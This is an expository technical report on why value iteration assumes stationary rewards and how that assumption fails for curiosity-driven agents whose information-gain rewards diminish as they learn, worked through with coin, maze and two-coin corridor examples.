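# Planning When Utility Changes With Learning: Why Discounting May Not Correct for Diminishing Returns on Information

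## What does it mean for an agent's utility to change as it learns?

In planning theory, an agent is anything that chooses one action after another, and its utility function (or reward function) scores each action in each situation. Most planning methods assume that utility is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation earns the same score whenever it occurs and whatever came before, as in a board game with fixed points for each capture. This assumption fails for an agent that acts in order to learn, because it scores an action by the information it expects to get. A source it has already sampled usually yields less new information, so the agent's actions change the scores of its later ones.

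Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, met this problem while building agents that explore only to learn. Their planning algorithm is exact only when utility is stationary, and theirs changed as the agents learned. They suggested that a discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces a reward's value for each step of delay, might correct part of the error. Judging that suggestion requires knowing exactly how and why information loses value.

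### An agent in an unknown maze

One of the worlds that Little and Sommer built is a maze of 36 rooms, six by six. Each room is a state, and in each the agent has four actions, one for each compass direction. The moves are noisy, so a step north most often ends in the room to the north but can end elsewhere. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The maze has 36 × 4 = 144 pairs of room and action, each with its own set of transition probabilities, which never change. The agent always sees which room it is in, but it doesn't know these probabilities at the start.

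Adding a reward $r(s,a)$ for every state and action turns the maze into a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) defines the reward from the environment as depending only on the state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The maze itself gives no reward, and the agent's only aim there is an accurate model of how the maze works, so any reward has to come from the learning.

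Measuring how much an agent has learned requires a description of what it believes. The agent's belief state is its current probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$, the unknown transition probabilities. The agent starts with a prior distribution and updates it after each observation using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each possible value of $\theta$ by the probability of the observation under that value, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The updated distribution, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next step.

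For some priors, the agent can update its estimates just by counting. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (Little and Sommer, 2011), an earlier version of the same work, gives the formula for a world in which every transition distribution is equally plausible at the outset. The estimated probability that an action leads to a given state is the number of times it has led there, plus one, divided by the number of tries plus the number of states. Suppose there are ten states, and the agent has tried an action five times and reached state 7 three times. The estimate for state 7 is (3+1)/(5+10), or about 0.27. One more arrival raises it to 5/16, or about 0.31. After a hundred tries and sixty arrivals, one more arrival raises the estimate only from 0.555 to 0.559.

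### Information gain, before and after the observation

The usual measure of how far an observation moves a belief is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, define the information gain from taking action $a$ and seeing outcome $o$, after a history $h$, as the divergence of the new belief from the old one:

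$$g(o) = \int p(\theta \mid h,a,o)\,\ln\frac{p(\theta \mid h,a,o)}{p(\theta \mid h)}\,d\theta$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

An agent that is choosing an action has not yet seen the outcome. It can still work out the gain for each possible outcome and average them, weighting each by the probability it currently assigns to that outcome. The average is the predicted information gain:

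$$\bar g(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid h,a)\, g(o)$$

This average is the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown parameter, conditional on the history and the action. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of new belief to old belief inside the logarithm equals $p(o,\theta)/(p(o)\,p(\theta))$, with every probability conditional on the same history and action. Multiplying the posterior in front of the logarithm by $p(o)$ gives the joint probability $p(o,\theta)$. The sum is therefore the average of $\ln\,[p(o,\theta)/(p(o)p(\theta))]$ over the joint distribution, which is the definition of mutual information.

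Mutual information is symmetric, so the outcome would reveal as much about $\theta$ as $\theta$ would reveal about the outcome. The second quantity is often easier to compute. It is the entropy of the next observation (its overall unpredictability) minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew $\theta$. The remaining entropy is noise, which the subtraction removes. For example, a coin that the agent knows to be fair is as unpredictable as a coin can be, but its predicted information gain is zero. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) illustrates the difference with a machine that displays random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. The agent has nothing to learn from the display, but if it is rewarded for surprising observations, it will keep the display running for ever.

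Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed valuing experiments by their expected information when the aim is to gain knowledge about the world, not to make a particular decision. Bernardo later showed that choosing the experiment with the most expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, given a suitable set of choices and a reasonable constraint on the utility function, which justifies calling information a utility.

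There is one complication of terms. The measure that Little and Sommer themselves call predicted information gain compares forecasts, where that of Sun and colleagues compares beliefs about $\theta$. Their agent holds a single best estimate $\hat\Theta$ of each transition distribution. It imagines each possible next state $s^*$, works out the revised estimate that would follow, and averages the divergences:

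$$\mathrm{PIG}(a,s) = \sum_{s^*} \hat\Theta_{ass^*}\, D_{KL}\!\left(\hat\Theta^{a,s\to s^*}_{as\cdot} \,\|\, \hat\Theta_{as\cdot}\right)$$

Little and Sommer prove that this average equals the expected fall in "missing information", the total divergence between the true transition probabilities and the agent's estimates. The average is also a mutual information, but between the next outcome and the outcome of repeating the same action, so it is smaller than the mutual information with $\theta$. In this report, "predicted information gain" means the mutual information with $\theta$ unless Little and Sommer's measure is named.

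### A coin of unknown bias

A coin is the smallest world in which an agent has something to learn. It has one state, one action, and an unknown probability of heads, $\theta$. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior, under which every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The first flip is then as likely to land heads as tails, so its entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the agent knew $\theta$, the flip's entropy would depend on $\theta$ and would average exactly 0.5 nats over the prior. The predicted information gain of the first flip is the difference, 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats.

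For a run of $n$ flips the same subtraction works. Under a uniform prior every number of heads from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the $\binom{n}{k}$ orderings of $k$ heads share that probability equally. The entropy of the whole sequence is therefore $\ln(n+1)$ plus the average of $\ln\binom{n}{k}$. The noise is 1/2 per flip. Hence

$$I(n) = \ln(n+1) + \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\ln\binom{n}{k} - \frac{n}{2}$$

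Before any flips, the agent expects the $n$th flip to be worth $I(n) - I(n-1)$. The expected total for two flips is ln 3 + (ln 2)/3 − 1 = 0.330, so the second adds 0.137. For three flips it is ln 4 + (2 ln 3)/4 − 3/2 = 0.436, so the third adds 0.106.

| Flip | Expected gain (nats) | Total so far (nats) | Bound 1/(2(n+1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.137 | 0.330 | 0.167 |
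| 3 | 0.106 | 0.436 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.854 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 1.900 | 0.0050 |

The right-hand column comes from a bound that Sun and colleagues prove. For an outcome with $S$ possibilities, the gain from one more sample is always below $(S-1)/(2n)$, where $n$ counts the observations so far plus the weight of the prior. A uniform prior on a coin weighs as much as two observations, so the bound for the $n$th flip is $1/(2(n+1))$. By the tenth flip the bound is close to the true value, and from there on $1/(2n)$ nats is a good enough estimate of the gain from a flip. Informally, this is because the plausible range of biases after $n$ flips has shrunk roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Information is the logarithm of that shrinkage, about $\tfrac12 \ln n$, and each further flip adds the slope of this curve, $1/(2n)$. The first ten flips bring 0.85 nats in total, and the next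 ninety bring only 1.05 more.

Little and Sommer's own measure falls faster still. By the chain rule for mutual information, it equals the predicted gain of the current flip minus the expected gain of the next. It is 0.057 nats for the first flip, 0.031 for the second and 0.019 for the third, and it declines roughly as $1/(2n^2)$. Over infinitely many flips, it sums to 0.193 nats, which equals the missing information that the agent starts with.

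An agent that knows only how much information a coin's first flip provides cannot tell how much more it could learn from later flips. *The Cost of Information*, a 2018 paper on how to price experiments, considers a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both cases equally likely. The paper points out that even infinitely many flips provide only about 3.6 times the information of a single flip, because they can reveal only which case holds, and that is worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The first flip is worth 0.193 nats, the same to three decimals as the first flip of the uniform coin, but ten flips of the uniform coin provide more information than any number of flips of the two-case coin.

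The two-case coin also shows why the score has to fall. At a constant 0.193 nats per flip, four flips would provide 0.77 nats, but the question contains only 0.69. The uniform coin has no such limit, since determining a real number exactly would take unlimited information, but its gain per flip still goes to zero. Caron and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent's posterior converges on the truth as data accumulate, the information gain from a further observation tends to zero.

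The expected information gain need not fall at every step. Sun and colleagues prove that later samples are never worth more than the first on average, but the gain can still rise after particular outcomes. With a uniform prior, after a coin has landed heads a hundred times in a row, the expected gain from the next flip is 0.00414 nats. If that flip lands tails, the expected gain from the one after it rises to 0.00446 nats, because the unexpected result makes the coin's bias less certain. The rises are small for this coin.

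The gains from single outcomes also need not add up to the agent's total change in belief. Suppose the first flip lands heads, which moves the agent's belief 0.193 nats from the prior. A second head would bring a gain of 0.072 nats and a tail would bring 0.265. Since the agent now gives heads a probability of 2/3, the average is the 0.137 in the table. If the second flip lands tails, the gains from the two flips sum to 0.458 nats, but the agent's belief is again balanced around one half and lies only 0.125 nats from the prior. *Principle of Information Increase* (2023), a work on the foundations of quantum theory, includes a derivation that scores a toss by the change in distance from the original prior, and on that score the tail is worth minus 0.068 nats. Sun and colleagues show that the discrepancy disappears in expectation, because the expected gain from two flips is the expected gain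 from the first plus the expected gain from the second. An agent can therefore treat information gain as an additive reward when it plans ahead, but not when it adds up what it has already seen.

### What changes, and what makes it change

The phrase "changing utility" covers at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

A reward can depend on time. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) gives the example of a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. An agent whose policy depends only on the current state cannot act optimally, because the best action alternates. The agent's actions have no effect on this alternation. If the state also includes whether the time step is odd or even, the reward becomes a fixed function of state and action.

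Information changes in value as the agent samples its source, not as time passes. If the uniform coin goes unflipped for a thousand steps, the next flip is still worth 0.193 nats, but after three flips the fourth is worth about 0.087. Flipping it doesn't change the value of flipping an unrelated coin. Exploration bonuses in practical machine learning mostly behave the same way. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) describes them as starting high and typically decreasing as experience accumulates, so the learning algorithm has to optimize a reward that keeps changing. A common bonus for reaching a state is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has visited that state. Creus Castanyer and colleagues observe that the visit counts are the only part of such a reward that changes, and that including them in the state makes the reward stationary.

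The same step works for information gain if the state includes the agent's whole belief. In the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process that Caron and colleagues use, each state pairs the agent's position with its current belief, so the predicted information gain is fixed for a given state and action. If the state is only the agent's room, the predicted gain from an action changes with every visit. Whether a curious agent's utility "changes" therefore depends on what one counts as the state. Including beliefs makes the state space much larger, because there are only 36 rooms but a vast number of possible beliefs about the 144 transition distributions.

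What someone ultimately wants can also change, and then the remedy fails. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model people whose preferences shift, so that the same person scores the same event differently at different times. Adding the person's current preferences to the state describes the shift correctly, but leaves open which preferences should be used to evaluate the event. This question doesn't arise for the coin-flipping agent, because it wants an accurate estimate of the bias both before the first flip and after the hundredth. Only the contribution of one more flip has gone down.

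### The caveat of 2013

Little and Sommer planned with value iteration, which computes long-run values by repeatedly adding one step's reward to the discounted value of the next state, using the agent's current predicted gains as rewards. In the discussion at the end of their paper, they noted that value iteration is optimal only when the utility is stationary, and that any utility that tries to capture learning progress "will necessarily change over time". Their agents still explored well in tests.

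They gave two reasons to hope that the damage is limited. First, each step through the maze changes the predicted gain only for the room-action pair the agent has just sampled, leaving the other 143 unchanged. Second, the gains fall steadily as observations accumulate, at least in the averages they plotted, so the discount factor in value iteration might capture the decline. They had set that factor to 0.95, mainly for the usual purpose of favouring earlier gains. They wrote only that discounting "may also help, in part", and that it can "potentially" capture the decline.

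Little and Sommer suggested three routes to a fuller solution: estimating the future decline directly, finding a different discounting mechanism that approximates it better, and studying how animals feed. A foraging animal depletes its patch, just as the agent uses up the information in a coin, and it has to decide when to spend energy on reaching a fresh one. In Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976), the animal leaves once the expected yield of its patch has dropped to the average over all patches, allowing for travel. Little and Sommer thought that extending this theorem to information might supply what value iteration lacks, but they left that work to others.

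## Why does value iteration need a utility that stays fixed?

Value iteration uses the same table of values for today and tomorrow. Deriving the method from a discounted sum of rewards shows where it needs the rewards to stay the same.

### From a sum of rewards to the Bellman equation

Suppose an agent starts in state $s_0$ and follows a fixed policy $\pi$. The value of that state is the expected sum of all the rewards to come, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay:

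$$V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots\right]$$

Every term after the first contains at least one factor of $\gamma$, which can come out in front:

$$V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,\big(r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma\, r(s_2,a_2) + \dots\big)\right]$$

The inner bracket is another discounted sum of rewards, starting from $s_1$. If $r$ is the same function tomorrow as today, the expected value of the bracket is $V^\pi(s_1)$, with the same $V^\pi$ as on the left. This step uses stationarity. If tomorrow's rewards came from a different function, we would need a separate value table for the bracket, and the equation would link two unknown tables instead of determining one. The transition probabilities must also stay fixed, as they do in Little and Sommer's maze.

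Letting the agent choose the best action in each state gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big]$$

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) represents the reward function as a vector $r$ with one entry for each state-action pair. If $P$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one pair to the next under a given policy, the values of the pairs are $r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots$. This sum assumes that utility stays fixed, because the same $r$ appears in every term. The planner therefore scores an action fifty steps away using the current rewards.

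### Three sweeps in a world with two rooms

Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by starting with any guess for each state's value, usually zero, and repeatedly plugging the guesses into the right-hand side to get new ones. One pass through all the states is called a sweep.

An example world has two rooms, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, which always succeed. Staying in A earns 1, staying in B earns 2, and moving earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9.

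| Sweep | A: stay | A: move | Value of A | B: stay | B: move | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 | 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42 | 3.42 | 2 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 5.42 | 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 | 5.42 |

After two sweeps, staying in A still looks better than moving to B. On the third sweep, moving looks better, because the calculation now reaches far enough ahead for B's higher reward to make up for the step lost in moving. The exact value of staying in B for ever is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. An agent in A can get there one step later, so moving is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, while staying in A for ever is worth only 10.

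The largest error in the table is 20 before the first sweep, then 18, 16.2 and 14.58. It falls by a tenth each time.

### Why the sweeps converge, and to what

The steady fall is a general property of the update. Take any two value tables, $V$ and $W$, whose largest difference in any state is $D$. Apply one sweep to each. For a given state and action, the two results are

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \quad\text{and}\quad r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,W(s')$$

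Subtracting one result from the other cancels the reward and leaves $\gamma$ times an average of the differences between $V$ and $W$. An average can't exceed the largest difference, $D$, so the two results lie within $\gamma D$ of each other. Choosing the best action doesn't widen this gap, because two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference between the corresponding options. One sweep therefore shrinks the distance between any two tables to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, which makes the update a contraction.

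The Bellman equation therefore has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. If two solutions were a distance $D$ apart, a sweep would leave both unchanged, so $D$ could be no larger than $\gamma D$ and must be zero. From any starting guess, the error after $k$ sweeps is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. With Little and Sommer's $\gamma$ of 0.95, cutting the error tenfold takes at most 45 sweeps. The argument fails at $\gamma = 1$, and in the two-room world the value of B would grow by 2 with every sweep, without limit.

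Because the reward cancels, the proof works for any fixed reward table. If the table is wrong, the sweeps converge just as smoothly, but to the optimal values for the wrong rewards. If every entry in the table is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, the values are within $\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true values. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the error in a value can be as large as $20\varepsilon$.

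Suppose staying in B earns 1.1, but the planner's table still lists 2. The planner sends an agent in A to B, expecting 18, but the move yields 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which is less than the 10 from staying in A. The planner wouldn't discover the mistake by running more sweeps.

### Rewards that are fixed, scheduled or dependent on the past

With fixed rewards and finitely many states and actions, an agent can act optimally by always taking the same action in the same state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) recalls the classical result that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy of this kind, called deterministic and stationary. Dynamic programming methods, including value iteration, can find such a policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition that transitions and rewards are stationary and Markovian, meaning that they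 depend only on the current state and action.

Rewards that change on a known timetable need one value table for each time step. Suppose the two-room agent has three steps left. Staying in A earns 1 at any time, but staying in B now earns 4 on the last step and nothing before it. The planner works backwards, a procedure called backward induction:

- On the last step, A is worth 1 and B is worth 4.
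- On the middle step, an agent in A can stay for 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 or move for 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so it should move. In B it should stay, which is also worth 3.6.
- On the first step, an agent in A can stay for 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24 or move for 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, so it should stay.

In state A, the best action is "stay" at the first step and "move" at the second. No stationary policy can do that, but a policy that also depends on the time step can if it stores extra tables. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes the same requirement for transition probabilities, where a process that changes at every stage needs a separate matrix for each stage.

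Backward induction doesn't work when rewards depend on what the agent has already done. To score a coin flip on the last step, the planner must know how many times the agent has already flipped that coin. That number depends on earlier choices, which the planner hasn't made yet because it works backward from the last step. It can only solve this by computing a separate value for each relevant past, which means including the past in the state.

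The state has to include information about the past, but not the full history. Boutilier and colleagues note that being Markov is a property of a model, not of the system it describes, and that a model in which the next state depends on the last $k$ states can always be turned into a larger Markov model. A fixed $k$ isn't enough for a coin, because every earlier flip affects how much the agent will learn from the next one. But the agent doesn't need the order of the flips, because the count of heads determines its belief. Ten flips of the uniform coin can produce 1,024 sequences but only eleven counts. In the maze, the belief state likewise holds what the agent needs from the past.

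*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) generalises this kind of compression to preferences that depend on history over a finite horizon. It merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after every common next step. Under Haskell's axioms, the merged histories form the smallest addition to the physical state that allows recursive evaluation. *Subjective functions* (2025) applies the same remedy to an agent that chooses its own goals, whose problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process once the state includes enough about the agent.

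### Diminishing returns on a running total

A utility can also have diminishing returns that don't come from information. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) studies agents that collect fixed rewards but care about a nonlinear function of the total. In many of its cases the function is concave, so each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before.

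Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the total reward it has collected, and it can choose between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 2.5 or nothing. If it has collected nothing so far, the sure reward gives a utility of 1 and the gamble gives an expected utility of 0.79. If it has already collected 10, the sure reward gives 3.317 and the gamble gives 3.349. The best choice changes even though the state and the options are the same, so the agent must keep track of its total.

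Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods and has three time steps left. It can complete three rides in the first neighbourhood, two in the second, or one in each. If the utility is the geometric mean of the two counts, only the balanced plan scores above zero. No fixed weights on the two kinds of ride would make that plan the best, because the second weight would have to be at least twice the first to beat three rides in the first neighbourhood, but no larger than the first to beat two rides in the second. The balanced plan also has the taxi take different actions in the same place, since it completes a ride in the first neighbourhood and then drives away.

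The ordinary Bellman equation fails here because the value of the future depends on what has gone before. Peng and colleagues compare a future worth (1, 1) with one worth (10, 0), scoring the totals by their product. On its own, (1, 1) is better, by 1 to 0. If the agent has already accumulated (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second future wins by 100 to 11. They prove a modified recursion that works:

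$$V(s,R,t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\; R + \gamma^{T-t}\, r(s,a),\; t-1\big)$$

Here $R$ is the accumulated reward, $t$ is the number of steps left and $T$ is the full length of the task. At $t = 0$ the value is the utility of $R$. The rewards in the recursion are still fixed, and the diminishing returns apply only at the end.

The extra state adds a lot of computation. The algorithm of Peng and colleagues rounds each accumulated reward down to a multiple of $\alpha$, and its running time grows with $(T/\alpha)^d$, where $d$ is the number of objectives. This takes far less computation than enumerating every history, but it is still exponential in $d$. They tested it on a 15 × 15 grid with a taxi, 100 steps and up to five queues of passengers. With five queues it reached a geometric mean of 2.31, against 1.18 for the best of four other methods and zero for the rest. It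 scored highest in most comparisons, but with two queues and a utility equal to the smaller count, it scored 3.0, while a policy that alternated between the best plans for each queue scored 4.1. This result doesn't contradict the algorithm's guarantee, which assumes finer rounding than the experiments used.

The expected information from a coin is also concave in the number of flips. An agent with several coins would need at least a running count for each, so its state space would grow exponentially too.

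Tracking the past helps with other objectives too. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) consider agents that care about the whole distribution of their total discounted reward, for example its average in the worst cases. For many such objectives, no stationary policy on the original states is optimal, which rules out standard value iteration. They add a "stock" of past reward to the state and update it from $c$ to $(c + r)/\gamma$ after each reward $r$. Dividing by $\gamma$ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. With the stock included, stationary policies can be optimal for many of these objectives, but the planner has to compute distributions of returns rather than the averages that value iteration computes.

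### Delaying two futures by the same amount

Besides fixed rewards, the Bellman equation assumes that delaying two futures by the same amount doesn't change their preference ranking. This second assumption comes from the form of the discounting. Taking $\gamma$ out of the sum left the original weights, 1, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on, inside the bracket. If the weights were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, no common factor could be taken out to leave the same weights.

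Economists know this assumption from Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, who showed that a few simple postulates about utility over an infinite future imply impatience for broad classes of consumption programmes. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state the stationarity postulate in symbols. For any consumption $\alpha$ and any two programmes $x$ and $y$,

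$$(\alpha, x) \succsim (\alpha, y) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad x \succsim y$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as" and $(\alpha, x)$ is the programme that begins with $\alpha$ and continues with $x$, one period later than before.

If the agent values a programme by adding up the utilities of its periods with weights $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$, the axiom requires exponential discounting. Putting $\alpha$ in front of a programme delays everything else by one period, so the weights $w_2, w_3, \dots$ must rank programmes exactly as $w_1, w_2, \dots$ do. They can do so only if one list is a multiple of the other, which makes each weight the same constant times the one before.

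The axiom alone doesn't require that constant to be below 1. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) lists three criteria without discounting that also satisfy it. Bleichrodt and colleagues obtain a constant between 0 and 1 by adding some technical conditions and a second axiom, that tradeoffs between today and tomorrow don't depend on later consumption. Their proof also corrects Koopmans's original treatment, which never specified which programmes the preferences covered and unintentionally required utility to be bounded.

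An agent can have Koopmans's stationarity without a stationary reward table, or the reverse. Suppose rewards are fixed but the agent weights them by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on at successive steps. It prefers 2 now to 3.5 one step later, since 3.5/2 = 1.75 is less than 2. If both are delayed by a step, it compares 2/2 = 1 with 3.5/3 = 1.17 and prefers the larger reward. The agent may therefore abandon its own plans even though its rewards haven't changed.

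A curious agent can break the axiom in a different way. Let coin A be the uniform coin, and let coin B land heads either 77% or 23% of the time, with both cases equally likely. The first flip of A is worth 0.193 nats and the first flip of B 0.154, so an agent with one flip prefers A. If both options instead begin with a flip of A, a second flip of A is worth only 0.137 nats, so the agent prefers to follow with B. Changing $\gamma$ can't undo this reversal, because $\gamma$ multiplies the value of both second flips equally. The agent does obey the axiom if the options are written as streams of nats instead of flips, because the first flip changes how many nats the second will yield without changing what the agent wants.

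### Which goals a Markov reward can express

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews research on which goals can be represented by a Markov reward, a fixed reward that depends only on the latest state and action. It restates a result that Abel, Ho and five co-authors proved in 2021, that when a goal is a set of acceptable policies, a Markov reward can't always make every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one.

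Suppose, for example, that an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and can press a left or a right button in each. The acceptable policies are those that press the same button in both rooms. With a Markov reward, a policy's value is the sum of the contributions from the button it presses in each room. The two acceptable policies (left-left and right-right) therefore have the same combined value as the two unacceptable ones (left-right and right-left), so no Markov reward can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

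Goals with several time scales cause a similar problem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that combining such goals consistently requires rewards that depend on more than the current state and action. Suppose two objectives start with equal weight, one discounted at 0.9 per step and the other at 0.5. After one step their weights are 0.9 and 0.5, and after two they are 0.81 and 0.25. To keep optimizing the original mixture, the agent has to know how much time has passed.

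Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found the exact boundary. They start with preferences over histories and over gambles between histories. A Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are equivalent to maximising the expected value of some utility. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, resembles Koopmans's axiom but also covers the strength of preferences. Putting the same transition $t$ in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their utility by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which may vary from one transition to another. Utility then has the form

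$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ placed in front.

An agent that values a history of coin flips by the information it has gained can't satisfy the fifth axiom. With the uniform coin, a single head and a single tail are each worth 0.193 nats, so their difference is zero. If a head comes before each, the totals become 0.265 nats for two heads and 0.458 for a head followed by a tail, a difference of 0.193. Multiplying zero by a discount factor can't produce that difference, so a Markov reward on flips and outcomes can't express this goal, even if every transition has its own discount factor.

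The four standard axioms still guarantee a kind of reward, but computing it generally takes a complete memory of the past. Bowling and colleagues define this reward as the change in utility when a transition is added to the history. For a second flip that lands heads, it is 0.072 nats if the first landed heads and 0.265 if the first landed tails. Abel and Ho list several other ways of specifying goals that express more than a Markov reward and still allow dynamic programming, including average reward, constraints and temporal logic (which can describe the order of events).

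## What goes wrong when the planner assumes that today's information gains will last?

A curious agent that plans with value iteration treats today's predicted information gains as the rewards for every later step. This shortcut is the fixed-reward approximation. Replanning as the agent learns reduces the resulting errors, but the approximation can still make the agent leave a source of information far too early.

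### One cycle of planning

Sun and colleagues set out the procedure as an algorithm for worlds like the maze. The agent repeats five steps:

1. Use the counts of past transitions to compute the predicted information gain of every state and action, along with the estimated transition probabilities.
2. Treat those gains as permanent rewards and solve the Bellman equation.
3. Take the best action in the current state.
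4. Observe the next state and add one to the count for that transition.
5. Recompute the gain and the probabilities for the state and action just tried, and return to step 2.

If $b$ is the agent's belief state and $\bar g_b(s,a)$ the predicted gain under that belief, step 2 solves

$$\tilde q_b(s,a) = \bar g_b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_b(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} \tilde q_b(s',a')$$

Belief-state planning solves a nearly identical equation:

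$$q_b(s,a) = \bar g_b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_b(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} q_{b'}(s',a')$$

Here $b'$ is the belief the agent will hold after seeing the move to $s'$. The only difference is the subscript on the right. When that subscript is $b$, the planner assumes that every later visit will yield the same gain as the first. With a discount factor of 0.95, it therefore values an action it can repeat forever at 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times the first gain.

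People accept this because it saves computation. Sun and colleagues' exact method evaluates every sequence of actions and outcomes, so the computation grows as $(n_o n_a)^\tau$ for $n_o$ outcomes, $n_a$ actions and $\tau$ steps of look-ahead. With four outcomes and four actions, planning ten steps ahead means evaluating about a trillion sequences. If the planner holds the belief fixed, it needs only one value for each pair of physical state and action.

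Agents that seek an external reward often use the same shortcut. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2012) describes an agent that plans with its average estimate of the world and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It updates its belief after each real step but never during planning. An earlier method by Kolter and Ng does the same, with a bonus that shrinks as $1/n$ after $n$ tries. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that standard dynamic programming can solve Kolter and Ng's equation because the posterior stays fixed.

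Some recent work still makes this assumption. In *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), the planner's prior over the unknown parameters stays fixed during an imagined sequence of steps. *CIG* (2026) distinguishes two things a curiosity reward can depend on: the data the agent has collected over its lifetime, and the steps already taken in the current imagined trajectory. The fixed-reward approximation ignores the imagined steps, so it counts much of the same information ten times when it evaluates a plan to flip one coin ten times.

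### Two coins and a corridor

A small example shows how this affects an agent's choices. The example and its figures are this report's own calculation, not a published result.

An agent starts at coin A. Coin B is ten moves away, at the end of a one-way corridor. Each coin has an unknown bias with a uniform prior, and learning about one reveals nothing about the other. The agent knows the layout. Each flip or move takes one time step, and moving provides no information. The agent plans over an unlimited future with a discount factor of 0.95, and its reward is the predicted information gain in nats.

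The first flip of a fresh coin is worth 0.193 nats. The fixed-reward planner therefore values endless flipping of a fresh coin at 0.193/0.05 = 3.86 nats. The true discounted total is

$$0.193 + 0.95 \times 0.137 + 0.95^2 \times 0.106 + \dots \approx 0.98$$

Reaching B takes ten steps, so the planner multiplies B's supposed 3.86 nats by $0.95^{10}$, or 0.599, and gets 2.31. It counts staying at A as worth twenty times A's current gain, so it leaves once that gain drops below 2.31/20 = 0.116 nats. The second flip of A is worth 0.137, so the agent makes it. The third is worth 0.104 if the first two flips matched and 0.110 if they didn't. Both are below 0.116, so the agent always leaves after two flips.

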